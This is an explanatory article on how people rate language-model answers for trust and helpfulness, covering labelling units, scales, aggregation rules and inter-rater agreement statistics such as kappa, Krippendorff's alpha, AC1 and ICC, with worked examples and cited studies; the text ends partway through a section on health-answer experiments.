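# Human rating of model answers for trust and helpfulness: labelling units, rater pools and agreement

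## What raters judge: dimensions, scales and units

In human rating of model answers, a person (the *rater*) reads a question and a language model's answer, judges the answer's quality against written definitions and examples (the *codebook*), and records a label or a number. A study draws its raters from a *rater pool*, such as paid crowdworkers or practising doctors. An answer often runs to a paragraph or more and can contain sound advice, a mistake and padding at the same time. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the rater had to judge and which piece of text the score covers.

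In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) paired each of 100 questions from users of a health app with one answer by a physician and two by language models. Three physicians rated every answer and could consult the codebook throughout. They judged whether the answer agreed with current medical knowledge (correctness), whether it addressed the patient's question (relevance) and whether it told the patient about risks.

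Researchers use such scores to compare systems. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a public comparison of systems from thirteen teams, in which raters at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology checked the reports that the systems wrote. Developers also use human judgements to train models. They collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, point out that this kind of training works with a single dimension of preference, so a rater's separate views on truth and usefulness must first be combined into one verdict. Human ratings are also the standard for checking a *model judge*,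 a language model that rates answers in place of a person. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-QA Arena*, compared several model judges with human raters on a sample of 700 questions, then used the one that came closest to the human raters to rate answers to the full set of about 16,000.

### Four meanings of trust

The *trust dimension* covers ratings of whether a reader can rely on the content as fact. Researchers measure it with at least four different questions, and the same sentence can pass one and fail another.

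The simplest dimension is whether a statement is true. For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields and had the specialists rate model answers to their own questions. For each sentence they asked, "Is every word of the claim factually correct?", with five replies from definitely correct to definitely incorrect. Raters need to know the subject or look it up, and they will sometimes remain in doubt. Codebooks differ sharply on how to label those cases. In *NewsBench*, by Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), fact-checkers marked a claim about current events false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and true in all ambiguous cases. Han and colleagues' codebook classifies information as untruthful if its truth is hard to determine. A vague claim about what "most states" think of the UN Security Council could therefore be marked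 true in one study and untruthful in the other, even if the raters agreed about the facts.

Whether a cited source supports a sentence is a separate question from whether the sentence is true. The raters in *ragR* (2026), a paper on a software package for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, judged support "by the supplied context only, not general truth". A sentence can therefore pass by accurately repeating a mistaken web page, and a true sentence fails if its citation is wrong. Judging support takes careful reading more than expertise, since everything the rater needs is in the passage.

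Raters also judge whether the source itself is reliable. Malaviya and colleagues let their specialists set the criterion, asking whether the evidence came from a website they would consider reliable. Wilde and colleagues had raters sort each source into one of six types, from primary documents to informal posts, and flag state-controlled outlets; a formula turned these labels into a score from 0 to 100. Source quality was a poor proxy for factual accuracy. When Wilde and colleagues scored four models in May 2026, using model judges that they had checked against expert labels, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average source quality (81.5), but only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims. GPT-5.5 scored 74.3 on sources, and 91.1% of its answers had no false claims. These percentages call for some caution because the factuality judge tended to reject claims that experts accepted, but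 that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Other studies measure what readers believe. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public, "How much would you trust the responses from this AI chatbot?", on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), and asked separately how accurate the response seemed. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) define trust as the user's belief that information is credible and factually correct, and asked people which of two responses they trusted more. *Beyond Belief* (2026) instead asked raters to estimate other people's trust: "How trustworthy would this claim feel to an average reader?" Raters can hardly be wrong about their own beliefs, but they can misjudge the average reader's. Both kinds of rating describe readers, so they are evidence about the answer only to the extent that belief follows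 accuracy.

### Helpfulness, relevance and completeness

The *helpfulness dimension* covers any rating of whether content serves the asker's need. Relevance is narrower and concerns only whether a sentence bears on the question. Completeness concerns what the answer leaves out. Neither guarantees helpfulness, since a single relevant sentence may be nearly useless and a complete answer may make the information the asker needed hard to find.

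Some studies keep these apart. Malaviya and colleagues asked whether the answer as a whole was useful and, sentence by sentence, whether each claim was relevant to answering the question. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, measured completeness with a list of "nuggets", the pieces of information that a good answer should contain, and checked support by cited documents separately. (Retrieval-augmented generation means that a system first searches a document collection and then writes its answer from what it found.)

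Other scales combine several qualities in one rating. The top score on the 0-to-4 helpfulness scale in *DRIFTLENS* (2026) requires a direct answer, complete and actionable information, and no irrelevant content, so a middling score could reflect missing information, padding or vagueness. Trust ratings can also depend on completeness. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), raters labelled answers to medical exam questions correct or incorrect, and had to label incomplete answers incorrect. An answer that contains only true statements but omits one necessary detail therefore gets the same label as an answer with a medical error. This rule is defensible for an exam, but the resulting percentage does not estimate how often a model gets its facts wrong.

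In RAG-QA Arena, the definitions of helpfulness and truthfulness overlap. Han and colleagues showed raters a question and two answers, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which was better. Their codebook defines helpful information as relevant to answering the question and truthful information as correct for answering it, and adds that "truthful information should also be helpful information". A complete answer includes as much helpful and truthful information as possible. Taken literally, these definitions allow information to be helpful without being truthful, but a true statement that doesn't help answer the question counts as neither helpful nor truthful.

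The raters also had to prefer an answer with no untruthful information to one with some and, if both had some, the one with less. They compared the amount of truthful or helpful information only when both answers were wholly truthful. This is a sensible enough way to pick a winner, but a vote doesn't show whether the chosen answer was more truthful or only fuller. Such data also can't show how closely truth and helpfulness are related, because the definitions partly settle that in advance.

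### What a scale can record

A yes/no scale records whether a text meets a standard, but not how close it comes. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues gave the same eight texts to four groups of five raters, and each group used a different method. Two of the five raters who answered yes/no questions wanted finer options and suggested "partly true" or "partly false".

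A three-point scale supplies that middle option. In the codebook in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), full support means that the cited passage backs every piece of information in the sentence, partial support means that it backs some of it, and no support means that it backs none. Because the partial support label does not show which part lacks backing, Lawrie and colleagues, whose raters used the same three labels, counted it as no support when they computed scores. Giving partial support half a point would have produced higher scores from the same labels.

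Bologna and colleagues asked raters how far they agreed with statements, such as that the answer is correct, on a five-point scale: disagree, partially disagree, neutral, partially agree and agree. Raters could express degrees of agreement, but they may have differed on where "partially" begins. The researchers later merged the five points into three because they found that separating "agree" from "partially agree" added variation but no value. Han and colleagues likewise merged "better" with "slightly better" when they compared people with model judges. Readers need to know both the scale that raters saw and the scale used for the published number, since the two often differ.

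In a pairwise preference, the rater only says which of two answers is better, or calls a tie, so no one has to decide what a "4" means. But the result doesn't show how good either answer is, and a dangerous answer can win if the other is worse. The number of pairs also grows quickly. Eight texts make 28 pairs, which took Popp and colleagues' raters 61 minutes on average to compare, against 26 minutes to rate the texts individually on a five-point scale. GPT-4 came first under all four methods in the study, while the order of the other models shifted. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that, with five raters per method, the study cannot support firm comparisons between models.

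### What a unit can record

The *labelling unit* is the piece of text that receives one label. If the unit is the whole answer, the rater can consider omissions, contradictions and balance. A missing warning, for instance, belongs to no particular sentence. However, a label on the whole answer doesn't show where any fault is.

Labelling each sentence shows which part of the answer a label applies to, but many sentences make no sense alone ("It should wear off within a day"). Bologna and colleagues therefore used *sentence-level labelling with context*, highlighting one sentence while keeping the question and the whole answer visible. They found that the better unit depended on the dimension. Raters can also judge a sentence on both dimensions. In *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), raters labelled whether the cited document supported a sentence and, in a separate step, whether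 the sentence contained something crucial to the request, something merely on topic or something irrelevant.

Most "partial" labels come from sentences that assert several things. Wilde and colleagues broke answers down further, into claims. A language model extracted statements that could stand alone, made a single assertion, were specific enough to check and kept the original meaning. Raters then judged each claim with the question, the full answer and its date at hand. The extraction step can introduce errors before any rater sees the text. Malaviya and colleagues considered such small claims too expensive and treated every sentence as one claim, so "claim" refers to different units in different studies. When the unit is a cited source, raters judge the source's standing but not how the answer used it.

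### One answer, labelled twice

Suppose someone asks, "How should I treat a small burn from a hot pan?", and a model replies with the four sentences below. A rater labels each sentence for whether it is true and whether it addresses the question.

| Sentence | True? | Addresses the question? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cool the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes. | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Then hold ice against the skin to stop the damage going deeper. | No | Yes |
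| 3. Cast-iron pans stay hot longer than thin aluminium ones. | Yes | No |
| 4. See a doctor if the burn is larger than your hand. | Yes | Yes |

Sentence 2 is the dangerous one, because ice can injure burned skin further. It sounds like the help the asker wanted, so a rater asked about relevance would mark it "yes". If the codebook defined helpfulness by what happens to the asker, the rating would be "no". Sentence 3 is true but doesn't help the asker, and under RAG-QA Arena's definitions it would not even count as truthful.

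The same rater could reasonably choose "partially agree", or 4 out of 5, on both dimensions when labelling the answer as a whole, because most of it is right and most of it is relevant. Those scores don't show that the mistake is an instruction the asker may follow within the minute. They also don't show that only two of the four sentences are both true and relevant, although three are true and three are relevant. The scores could have been the same if one sentence had been both false and irrelevant and the other three had been good, with half as many faulty sentences. Sentence labels show this difference, but they still give the ice and the cast iron equal weight, so measuring harm requires a separate question.

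### From many labels to one score

An *aggregation rule* turns several labels into one score, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the labels. Simple shares give the burn answer 0.75 for both truth and relevance. Bologna and colleagues failed an answer on correctness if any sentence was incorrect and passed it on relevance if any sentence was relevant, so the burn answer would score 0 and 1. The gap between the two kinds of rule widens as answers get longer. In Wilde and colleagues' data, answers by Claude Opus 4.7 had about 17 claims each. Based on the same labels, 41.1% of these answers contained at least one false claim, while the average share of false claims in an answer was 4.3%. Labels from several raters also need a rule. Han and colleagues took the majority label of three raters and recorded a tie when there was no majority, whereas Wilde and colleagues passed disagreements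 to a senior expert. Kraus and Kroll argue that researchers should keep the spread of labels on subjective questions, because it reflects real differences between people as well as mistakes. The order of the steps can also change the outcome. Suppose three raters each mark a different sentence of an answer as false. A majority vote on each sentence clears them all. But if each rater's labels are first turned into a verdict on the answer, with one false sentence enough to fail it, all three verdicts are "incorrect".

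## How agreement is calculated, and why coefficients disagree

A majority vote reduces three labels to one and doesn't record how often the raters disagreed, so most studies report agreement separately. High agreement suggests that other raters from the same pool would have given similar labels, but it doesn't show that the labels are right.

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of items to which both raters give the same label. With three or more raters, researchers usually take the share of rater pairs that match. But raters can agree by luck. If two people each marked a random 95 of 100 sentences "correct" without reading any of them, they would still agree on about 90. A *chance-corrected coefficient* subtracts the agreement that luck would produce. Statisticians model luck differently, so the same labels can score below zero on one coefficient and almost 0.9 on another.

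### Two tables with 90% agreement

Suppose two raters, A and B, label 100 sentences as correct or wrong and agree on 90 of them. The agreement could look like either row of this table.

| | Both say correct | Both say wrong | Only A says wrong | Only B says wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 |

Most coefficients for such labels have the same form:

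coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90 in both rows, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement below chance. The coefficients differ in how they define Pₑ.

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters and unordered categories (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999, *Beyond kappa*). He defined chance agreement, Pₑ, as the agreement expected if each rater kept their usual mix of labels but assigned them without looking at the sentences. In the skewed table, each rater labels 95% of the sentences "correct", so by chance both would label 0.95 × 0.95 of them "correct" and 0.05 × 0.05 "wrong". Pₑ is therefore 0.905, slightly more than the observed agreement of 0.90, and kappa is −0.05. In the balanced table, Pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80.

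Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters per item, and different people may rate different items. If an item has m labels and nⱼ of them fall in category j, the agreement on that item is Σnⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / m(m − 1), the share of rater pairs that match. Pₒ is the average over items. For Pₑ, Fleiss pooled everyone's labels and summed the squares of the category shares, Σpⱼ². Pooling matters when there is a *leniency difference*, meaning that one rater consistently scores higher than another. Suppose one rater accepts 80 of 100 sentences and the other accepts 40, all among those 80. They agree on 60 sentences. Cohen's kappa is 0.29 because its chance term uses each rater's own acceptance rate, while Fleiss' kappa, which uses the pooled rate, is 0.17.

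Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between labels that different raters gave the same item. Dₑ is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole collection. For unordered categories, the nominal distance between two labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Alpha also works with missing labels, which is convenient when each rater sees only part of the data.

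With two raters and two categories, the formula simplifies to α = 1 − (n − 1)d / (n₀n₁), where n is the number of labels, d the number of items on which the raters differ, and n₀ and n₁ the number of times each label occurs. In Krippendorff's own example, two people agree on six of ten items and use one label 14 times and the other six times. Alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6), or 0.095, so their 60% agreement is barely better than chance. The skewed table gives 1 − (199 × 10) / (190 × 10), or −0.05. Nominal alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction that shrinks as the number of labels grows.

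Randolph's kappa calculates chance agreement as if raters picked each category with equal probability, whatever their actual habits, so Pₑ is 1/q for q categories. With two categories Pₑ is always 0.50, and both tables score 0.80. For two raters, Randolph's kappa is the same as S, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed in 1954.

Gwet (2008) proposed AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. AC1 assumes that raters guess on only some of the items and that, when they guess, they pick each category with equal probability. Because guessing can't be observed, Gwet inferred it from the labels, assuming more guessing when they are spread more evenly over the categories. This gives Pₑ = Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (q − 1). In the skewed table, Pₑ is only 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89.

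| Coefficient | Pₑ, skewed | Value, skewed | Pₑ, balanced | Value, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (nominal) | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0.497 | 0.80 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.095 | 0.89 | 0.500 | 0.80 |

### The prevalence effect

In the *prevalence effect*, kappa and alpha fall towards or below zero when nearly all items get the same label, even if raters mostly agree. Trust ratings are especially prone to this because most sentences in a good model's answers are correct.

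Park, Baek and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *MARCH*, a set of ambiguous questions with model-written answers. Raters answered several yes-or-no questions about each of 60 items. Two of those questions had the same average pairwise agreement, 0.989, but very different values of Fleiss' kappa. Kappa was 0.851 for whether the reworded versions of an item resolved its ambiguity, and −0.006 for whether the long answer matched the short answers it had to combine.

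The figures are consistent with three labels per item and a single dissenting label on each question, although the paper reports five raters. They also imply that all the raters rejected the same two items on the first question, while the dissenting label was the only "no" on the second. The two unanimous rejections would account for the whole difference. The paper's main text gives 0.89 and 0.95 for what appear to be the same two questions, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

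Park and colleagues attribute the negative value to the prevalence effect, citing the high raw agreement. They are right that it doesn't indicate widespread disagreement among the raters. But the raters never agreed on a single failure, so the sample offers almost no evidence that they could recognise one.

In the skewed table, each rater flagged five sentences as wrong, but they never flagged the same one. It helps to calculate agreement separately for each label. Of the 190 "correct" labels, 180 matched the other rater's label (95%), but none of the ten "wrong" labels did. If the goal is to find false sentences, a kappa near zero is a fair summary of the raters' agreement.

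In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), a low kappa did point to a real fault. Three of the researchers checked model answers to mathematics and logic problems against reference answers. On 100 shared outputs, raters A and B agreed 84.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.38 and an AC1 of 0.82. These values imply a chance agreement of about 0.74 for kappa and 0.11 for AC1.

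The third rater, C, agreed with A on 14 of the 16 disputed outputs and with B on one. The raters also judged control outputs that both of the study's automatic scoring methods had marked wrong. B accepted 12 of 27 as correct, A accepted 1 of 23, and C accepted none of 26. Someone who saw only the AC1 of 0.82 would have had little reason to check B's ratings.

In another task from the same study, two raters sorted 150 answers into those with reasoning, those with extra text but no reasoning, and bare answers. They agreed on 82%, slightly less than A and B, yet kappa was 0.67. The labels were less lopsided, and the implied chance agreement was only about 0.45.

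### AC1 and Randolph's kappa as remedies

Gwet presents AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa, and stability is its main attraction. If the two raters in the skewed table had both flagged one of the 90 sentences they both accepted, percent agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would rise from −0.05 to 0.11. With two such sentences kappa would be 0.23, and with five it would be 0.44. Even with five, AC1 would fall only from 0.89 to 0.88, and Randolph's kappa would stay at 0.80. Xie (2013), who compared kappa and AC1 using S as a reference, also argues that AC1 is better.

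There is also a case against Cohen's model of chance. A rater who was only guessing could not know that 95% of the sentences were correct. If the labels are lopsided because most of the sentences really are correct, it seems harsh to attribute the imbalance to the raters' habits and count most of their agreement as luck.

But the two raters from the earlier example, who mark a random 5% of sentences as wrong without reading them, have an expected agreement of 90.5%. Their Cohen's kappa is 0, as it should be. Their Randolph's kappa is 0.81 and their AC1 is about 0.90, slightly more than for the pair in the skewed table. So when labels are lopsided, the raters' flags could be noise even if Randolph's kappa or AC1 is high.

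With agreement fixed at 90%, AC1 rises from 0.80 to 0.89 as the labels become more lopsided, while kappa falls. For two categories, AC1's chance term equals the *disagreement* that pooled random labelling would produce (1 − 0.905 = 0.095 in the lopsided case), so the two coefficients correct for different quantities. Vach and Gerke (2023) reviewed whether AC1 can replace kappa and concluded that it can't.

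Another weakness of Randolph's kappa is that it depends on how many labels the codebook offers. If the raters in the worked tables had also had a "can't tell" option that neither used, their score would rise from 0.80 to 0.85. With two categories, Randolph's kappa is twice the percent agreement minus one, so it gives no information beyond the percent agreement.

Both coefficients are reasonable to report alongside kappa, but they shouldn't replace it when raters are looking for rare errors. The full table of counts is better than any of them because readers can use it to compute whichever coefficient they prefer. For two raters and a yes/no question, the table has only four numbers.

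### Near misses and numerical scores

On a five-point scale, the nominal coefficients treat a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced partial credit for ratings that are close. The researcher chooses the weights that set this credit, so two weighted kappas are comparable only if they use the same weights.

Krippendorff's alpha accounts for near misses by weighting each disagreement by the distance between the two labels. Under the ordinal distance, two ranks are further apart the more labels lie between them. The calculation adds the number of labels in the two ranks and all ranks in between, subtracts half of the labels in the two end ranks, and squares the result. In Krippendorff's worked example, raters used rank 1 nine times, rank 2 thirteen times and rank 3 ten times. The distance between ranks 1 and 2 is 11² = 121, and the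 distance between ranks 1 and 3 is 22.5², or about 506. An alpha is hard to interpret without knowing which distance was used, because the same ratings give 0.743 with the nominal distance, 0.815 with the ordinal distance and 0.849 with the interval distance, which squares the numerical difference.

For numerical scores, many researchers use an intraclass correlation, or ICC. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items:

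ICC(2,1) = Vᵢₜₑₘ / (Vᵢₜₑₘ + Vᵣₐₜₑᵣ + Vₑᵣᵣₒᵣ)

Vᵢₜₑₘ is the variance between items, Vᵣₐₜₑᵣ the variance due to leniency differences, and Vₑᵣᵣₒᵣ everything else. The "2" marks a design in which the same raters score every item and stand for a larger rater pool, and the "1" means that the figure describes one rater's scores. ICC(2,k) describes the average of k raters, and the formula divides Vᵣₐₜₑᵣ and Vₑᵣᵣₒᵣ by k. In practice, researchers calculate both from the mean squares (MS) of an analysis of variance with n items and k raters:

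ICC(2,1) = (MSᵢₜₑₘ − MSₑᵣᵣₒᵣ) / [MSᵢₜₑₘ + (k − 1)MSₑᵣᵣₒᵣ + k(MSᵣₐₜₑᵣ − MSₑᵣᵣₒᵣ)/n]

ICC(2,k) = (MSᵢₜₑₘ − MSₑᵣᵣₒᵣ) / [MSᵢₜₑₘ + (MSᵣₐₜₑᵣ − MSₑᵣᵣₒᵣ)/n]

An ordinary correlation ignores differences in leniency between raters. If one rater always scored a point below another, the correlation would be 1, but ICC(2,1) would be lower.

### Restricted range

Numerical scores have their own version of the prevalence effect, in which the ICC falls because the items differ less, even though the raters are no worse. If Vᵢₜₑₘ is 1 and the other two variances add up to 0.5, ICC(2,1) is 0.67. If the same raters, with the same errors, score a set of answers that are all about equally good, so that Vᵢₜₑₘ is only 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.33.

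Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, give an example of agreement measures that disagree, though it comes from ratings of people rather than model answers. Medical students practised vaccination counselling with an actor who played a hesitant parent, and communication experts scored the overall impression from 1 to 5. To check agreement, all four experts rated the same five sessions, and two of them rated a sixth. Pairs of experts gave the same score 42% of the time and came within one point 94% of the time, but the ordinal alpha was only 0.24. Hallmen and André attribute the low alpha to the narrow range of quality in those six sessions. Their explanation is supported by ICCs of 0.77 to 0.85 for other sessions from the same project that had two ratings each, but six sessions are far too few to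 settle it.

In a second set of recordings, four school counselling experts each rated the overall helpfulness of the same 24 practice conversations between teachers and parents. Exact agreement was 47% and agreement within one point was 97%, close to the figures for the vaccination sessions, but alpha was 0.52. The comparison is loose because the helpfulness scale appears to have had four points instead of five, which makes agreement within one point more likely. It still shows that "94% within one point" means little when most scores are 3s and 4s, since two raters who chose between 3 and 4 by tossing a coin would reach 100%.

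Jang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap between percentage agreement and alpha when they evaluated *MedTutor*, a system that writes teaching material from radiology reports. Radiologists scored the material from 1 to 5. For one model's texts, they gave the same score 50% of the time and came within one point 94% of the time, but alpha was −0.228. Jang and colleagues read the negative values as systematic disagreement. That may be too strong, because the radiologists' scores were positively correlated (0.325). The same pattern could arise if the scores fell in a narrow range and some radiologists were more lenient than others. The remedy would then be calibrating the raters rather than rewriting the criteria.

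### What averaging several raters does

Averaging cancels out some of the raters' individual errors. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If a single rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

Rₖ = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

For Hallmen and André's helpfulness ratings, ICC(2,1) was 0.53, so the formula predicts (4 × 0.53) / (1 + 3 × 0.53) = 2.12 / 2.59, or 0.82 for four raters. This matches the reported ICC(2,k). The match is expected because ICC(2,k) follows from ICC(2,1) by this formula, but it confirms that the two figures describe the same ratings and differ only in how many raters are averaged. Two raters would reach 0.69, and it would take eight to reach 0.90.

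The relevant ICC depends on how the study uses the scores. If four raters score a small subset and one rater scores everything else, the four-rater ICC overstates the reliability of most of the data. Hallmen and André's main data have one expert's overall rating per session, so they describe the data as containing that expert's measurement error.

Unreliable scores also weaken the observed correlation between two dimensions. In the same 24 conversations, the four experts' average helpfulness score correlated at 0.57 with a single expert's overall rating. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Hallmen and André arrived at about 0.86, in line with 0.57 / √(0.82 × 0.53). Someone who finds a modest correlation between trust and helpfulness should therefore check how reliable each rating was before concluding that the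 two are weakly related.

A reliable average can still be wrong. Spearman–Brown assumes that raters' errors are independent, and averaging doesn't reduce errors they share. If all four raters believe that ice is good for a burn, all four will mark that advice as true, and adding raters with the same belief will only make the wrong score more stable. Agreement statistics can't detect shared errors. Detecting them requires a check against a source outside the rater pool, such as a medical guideline or a specialist.

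### Thresholds

Researchers often describe a coefficient with a verbal label. The most familiar scale comes from a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called kappas of 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They introduced the labels to discuss one example, neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

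Krippendorff sets stricter limits, recommending that researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. These limits go back to a 1969 study of television violence, in which he and his colleagues adopted roughly the same cut-offs as their reporting policy. In his 1994 guidelines for psychological tests, Domenic Cicchetti rated an ICC below 0.40 as poor, 0.40 to 0.59 as fair, 0.60 to 0.74 as good and 0.75 or more as excellent.

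None of these cutoffs is based on calculating how much disagreement a study can tolerate, and the same ratings can receive very different labels. For the counselling experts' helpfulness ratings, Cicchetti's guidelines rate a single expert's scores as fair (0.53) and the four-expert average as excellent (0.82). The alpha of 0.52 is too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard, but it would count as moderate on Landis and Koch's scale if that scale were applied to alpha.

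In *MedTutor*, the radiologists' ratings of one model's textbook summaries had a kappa of 0.812, which Jang and colleagues call "substantial", and an alpha of 0.627, which they describe as approaching the acceptable threshold. The radiologists gave identical scores only 66% of the time, and ordinary kappa can't exceed percent agreement, so this kappa must use partial credit or a coarser scale. Jang and colleagues don't specify which. Landis and Koch's labels weren't meant for AC1 either. If they were applied to both coefficients on the skewed table, kappa would be "poor" (their term for a kappa below zero) and AC1 would be "almost perfect".

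A more useful standard depends on the decision the scores will be used to make. Scores reliable enough to rank two systems over a thousand answers may be far too noisy to decide whether a single answer is safe to show a patient.

### Confidence intervals and small samples

Every coefficient is an estimate from a sample of items, and many projects have only a small subset rated twice, which makes the estimate less precise. Randolph's kappa is the simplest example because its chance term is fixed, so an interval for percent agreement converts directly to one for kappa. If two raters agree on 90 of 100 yes/no labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94% for percent agreement and from 0.65 to 0.89 for Randolph's kappa. If they agree on 18 of 20, percent agreement is again 90%, but the interval for Randolph's kappa runs from 0.40 to 0.94, or from fair to almost perfect on Landis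 and Koch's scale.

For alpha and most other coefficients, researchers can use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval. They draw items at random from their sample, putting each one back before the next draw, and recompute the coefficient. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, used 300 repetitions to compare groups of human raters with groups in which a language model replaced one person. Their human raters' alpha for the truthfulness of political statements was 0.098 ± 0.004. The ± 0.004 is the spread of the averages over ten runs of the bootstrap, not a confidence interval for alpha, and it would shrink with more repetitions even if nobody rated another statement.

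He and colleagues also give a formula for the number of items needed to establish a minimum alpha:

N = z²(1 + α)(3 − α) / [4(1 − α)p(1 − p)]

Here p is the prevalence of a label and z is the normal-distribution value for the desired confidence level. For an alpha of 0.80 and p = 0.17, they calculate 32 items, but they used the confidence level itself, 0.95, as z. The correct z for a one-sided 95% level is 1.645, which gives about 95 items. A label that makes up only 5% of the total, as "wrong" does in the skewed table, requires about 280 items.

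The bootstrap can't fix the problem that rare labels cause. The raters never flagged the same sentence in the skewed table, so resampling it can't produce a joint flag, and the interval for kappa lies entirely at or below zero. Yet a new sample of 100 sentences with just two joint flags could give a kappa of 0.23. It works better to have two people rate more of the items likely to be wrong, such as those that a first rater or an automatic check has flagged. To get a coefficient for the whole dataset, researchers then need to weight the results back to the original mix.

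Raters are a sample, just as items are, but Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, pointed out that the variance estimates then in the literature accounted only for the choice of items. A confidence interval based on such an estimate describes how the same raters would agree on new items, and is a poor guide to how other raters from the pool would agree. Counting pairs of ratings can also hide how few items and raters there are. The alpha of 0.24 for the vaccination sessions is based on 31 pairs, but they come from six sessions and four experts.

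## Experiments on the labelling unit and the context shown

Agreement depends on the task as well as on the raters. To find out how much, researchers have had people rate the same kind of text whole or in pieces, and with or without the surrounding text. Most of these experiments used summaries, translations or dialogues. CQA-EVAL, by Bologna and colleagues, used health answers, but it built on an earlier result on summaries.

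### Summaries rated whole and in pieces

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) used two designs to rate faithfulness, meaning whether a summary states only what its source document states or clearly implies. The 120 summaries covered science fiction stories and biomedical articles, and some were written by people and some by models. In one design, three raters scored each summary as a whole, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the articles. In the other, the researchers split the summaries at conjunctions and punctuation into roughly clause-length pieces. Three raters marked each piece faithful or unfaithful, and the share of faithful pieces was the summary's score.

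Raters' scores for the same summary were much closer together in the second design. On a common 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. It fell less, from 11.7 to 9.3, for article summaries by models that the researchers had prevented from copying long phrases from the source.

The spread between raters can shrink without agreement improving, because averaging many yes/no labels tends to pull all the scores closer together, and the differences between good and bad summaries may shrink just as much. Krishna and colleagues also estimated two quantities that people use such scores for: each system's average score and the correlation between human scores and automatic measures. Clause labels gave narrower confidence intervals for both, and the systems came out in the same order with either design. Together,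 these results are fairly good evidence that the clause labels still captured differences in summary quality.

The comparison for the stories is flawed, though, because Krishna and colleagues took the whole-summary scores from an earlier study, which had hired its own raters. The largest improvement therefore reflects different raters and instructions as well as a different labelling unit.

### Health answers rated whole and by sentence

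Bologna and colleagues asked whether the benefit extends beyond faithfulness. Their 300 answers came in equal numbers from physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. They hired six physicians with 3 to 15 years of experience in patient care and split them into two groups of three, each of which rated the answers to 50 questions.

The physicians first rated ten batches of whole answers, usually nine answers to a batch, and then eight batches of new answers by sentence. For the sentence ratings, they labelled up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer, each highlighted in its place. They then rated the first set of answers by sentence and the second set as wholes. Alternating the designs stops practice or fatigue from favouring one of them, although by the second half the physicians had already read every answer once.

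Bologna and colleagues calculated Randolph's kappa for the whole-answer ratings and, in two ways, for the sentence ratings. They first compared the physicians' labels sentence by sentence on the merged three-point scale. They then turned each physician's sentence labels into a yes/no verdict on the answer. An answer failed on correctness if at least one sentence was incorrect, and passed on relevance or risk disclosure if at least one sentence was suitable.

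The table gives the percent agreement that each kappa implies in brackets.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence | Verdict built from sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 (83%) | 0.90 (93%) | 0.88 (94%) |
| Relevance | 0.71 (81%) | 0.32 (55%) | 0.29 (65%) |
| Risk disclosure | 0.24 (49%) | 0.43 (62%) | 0.27 (64%) |

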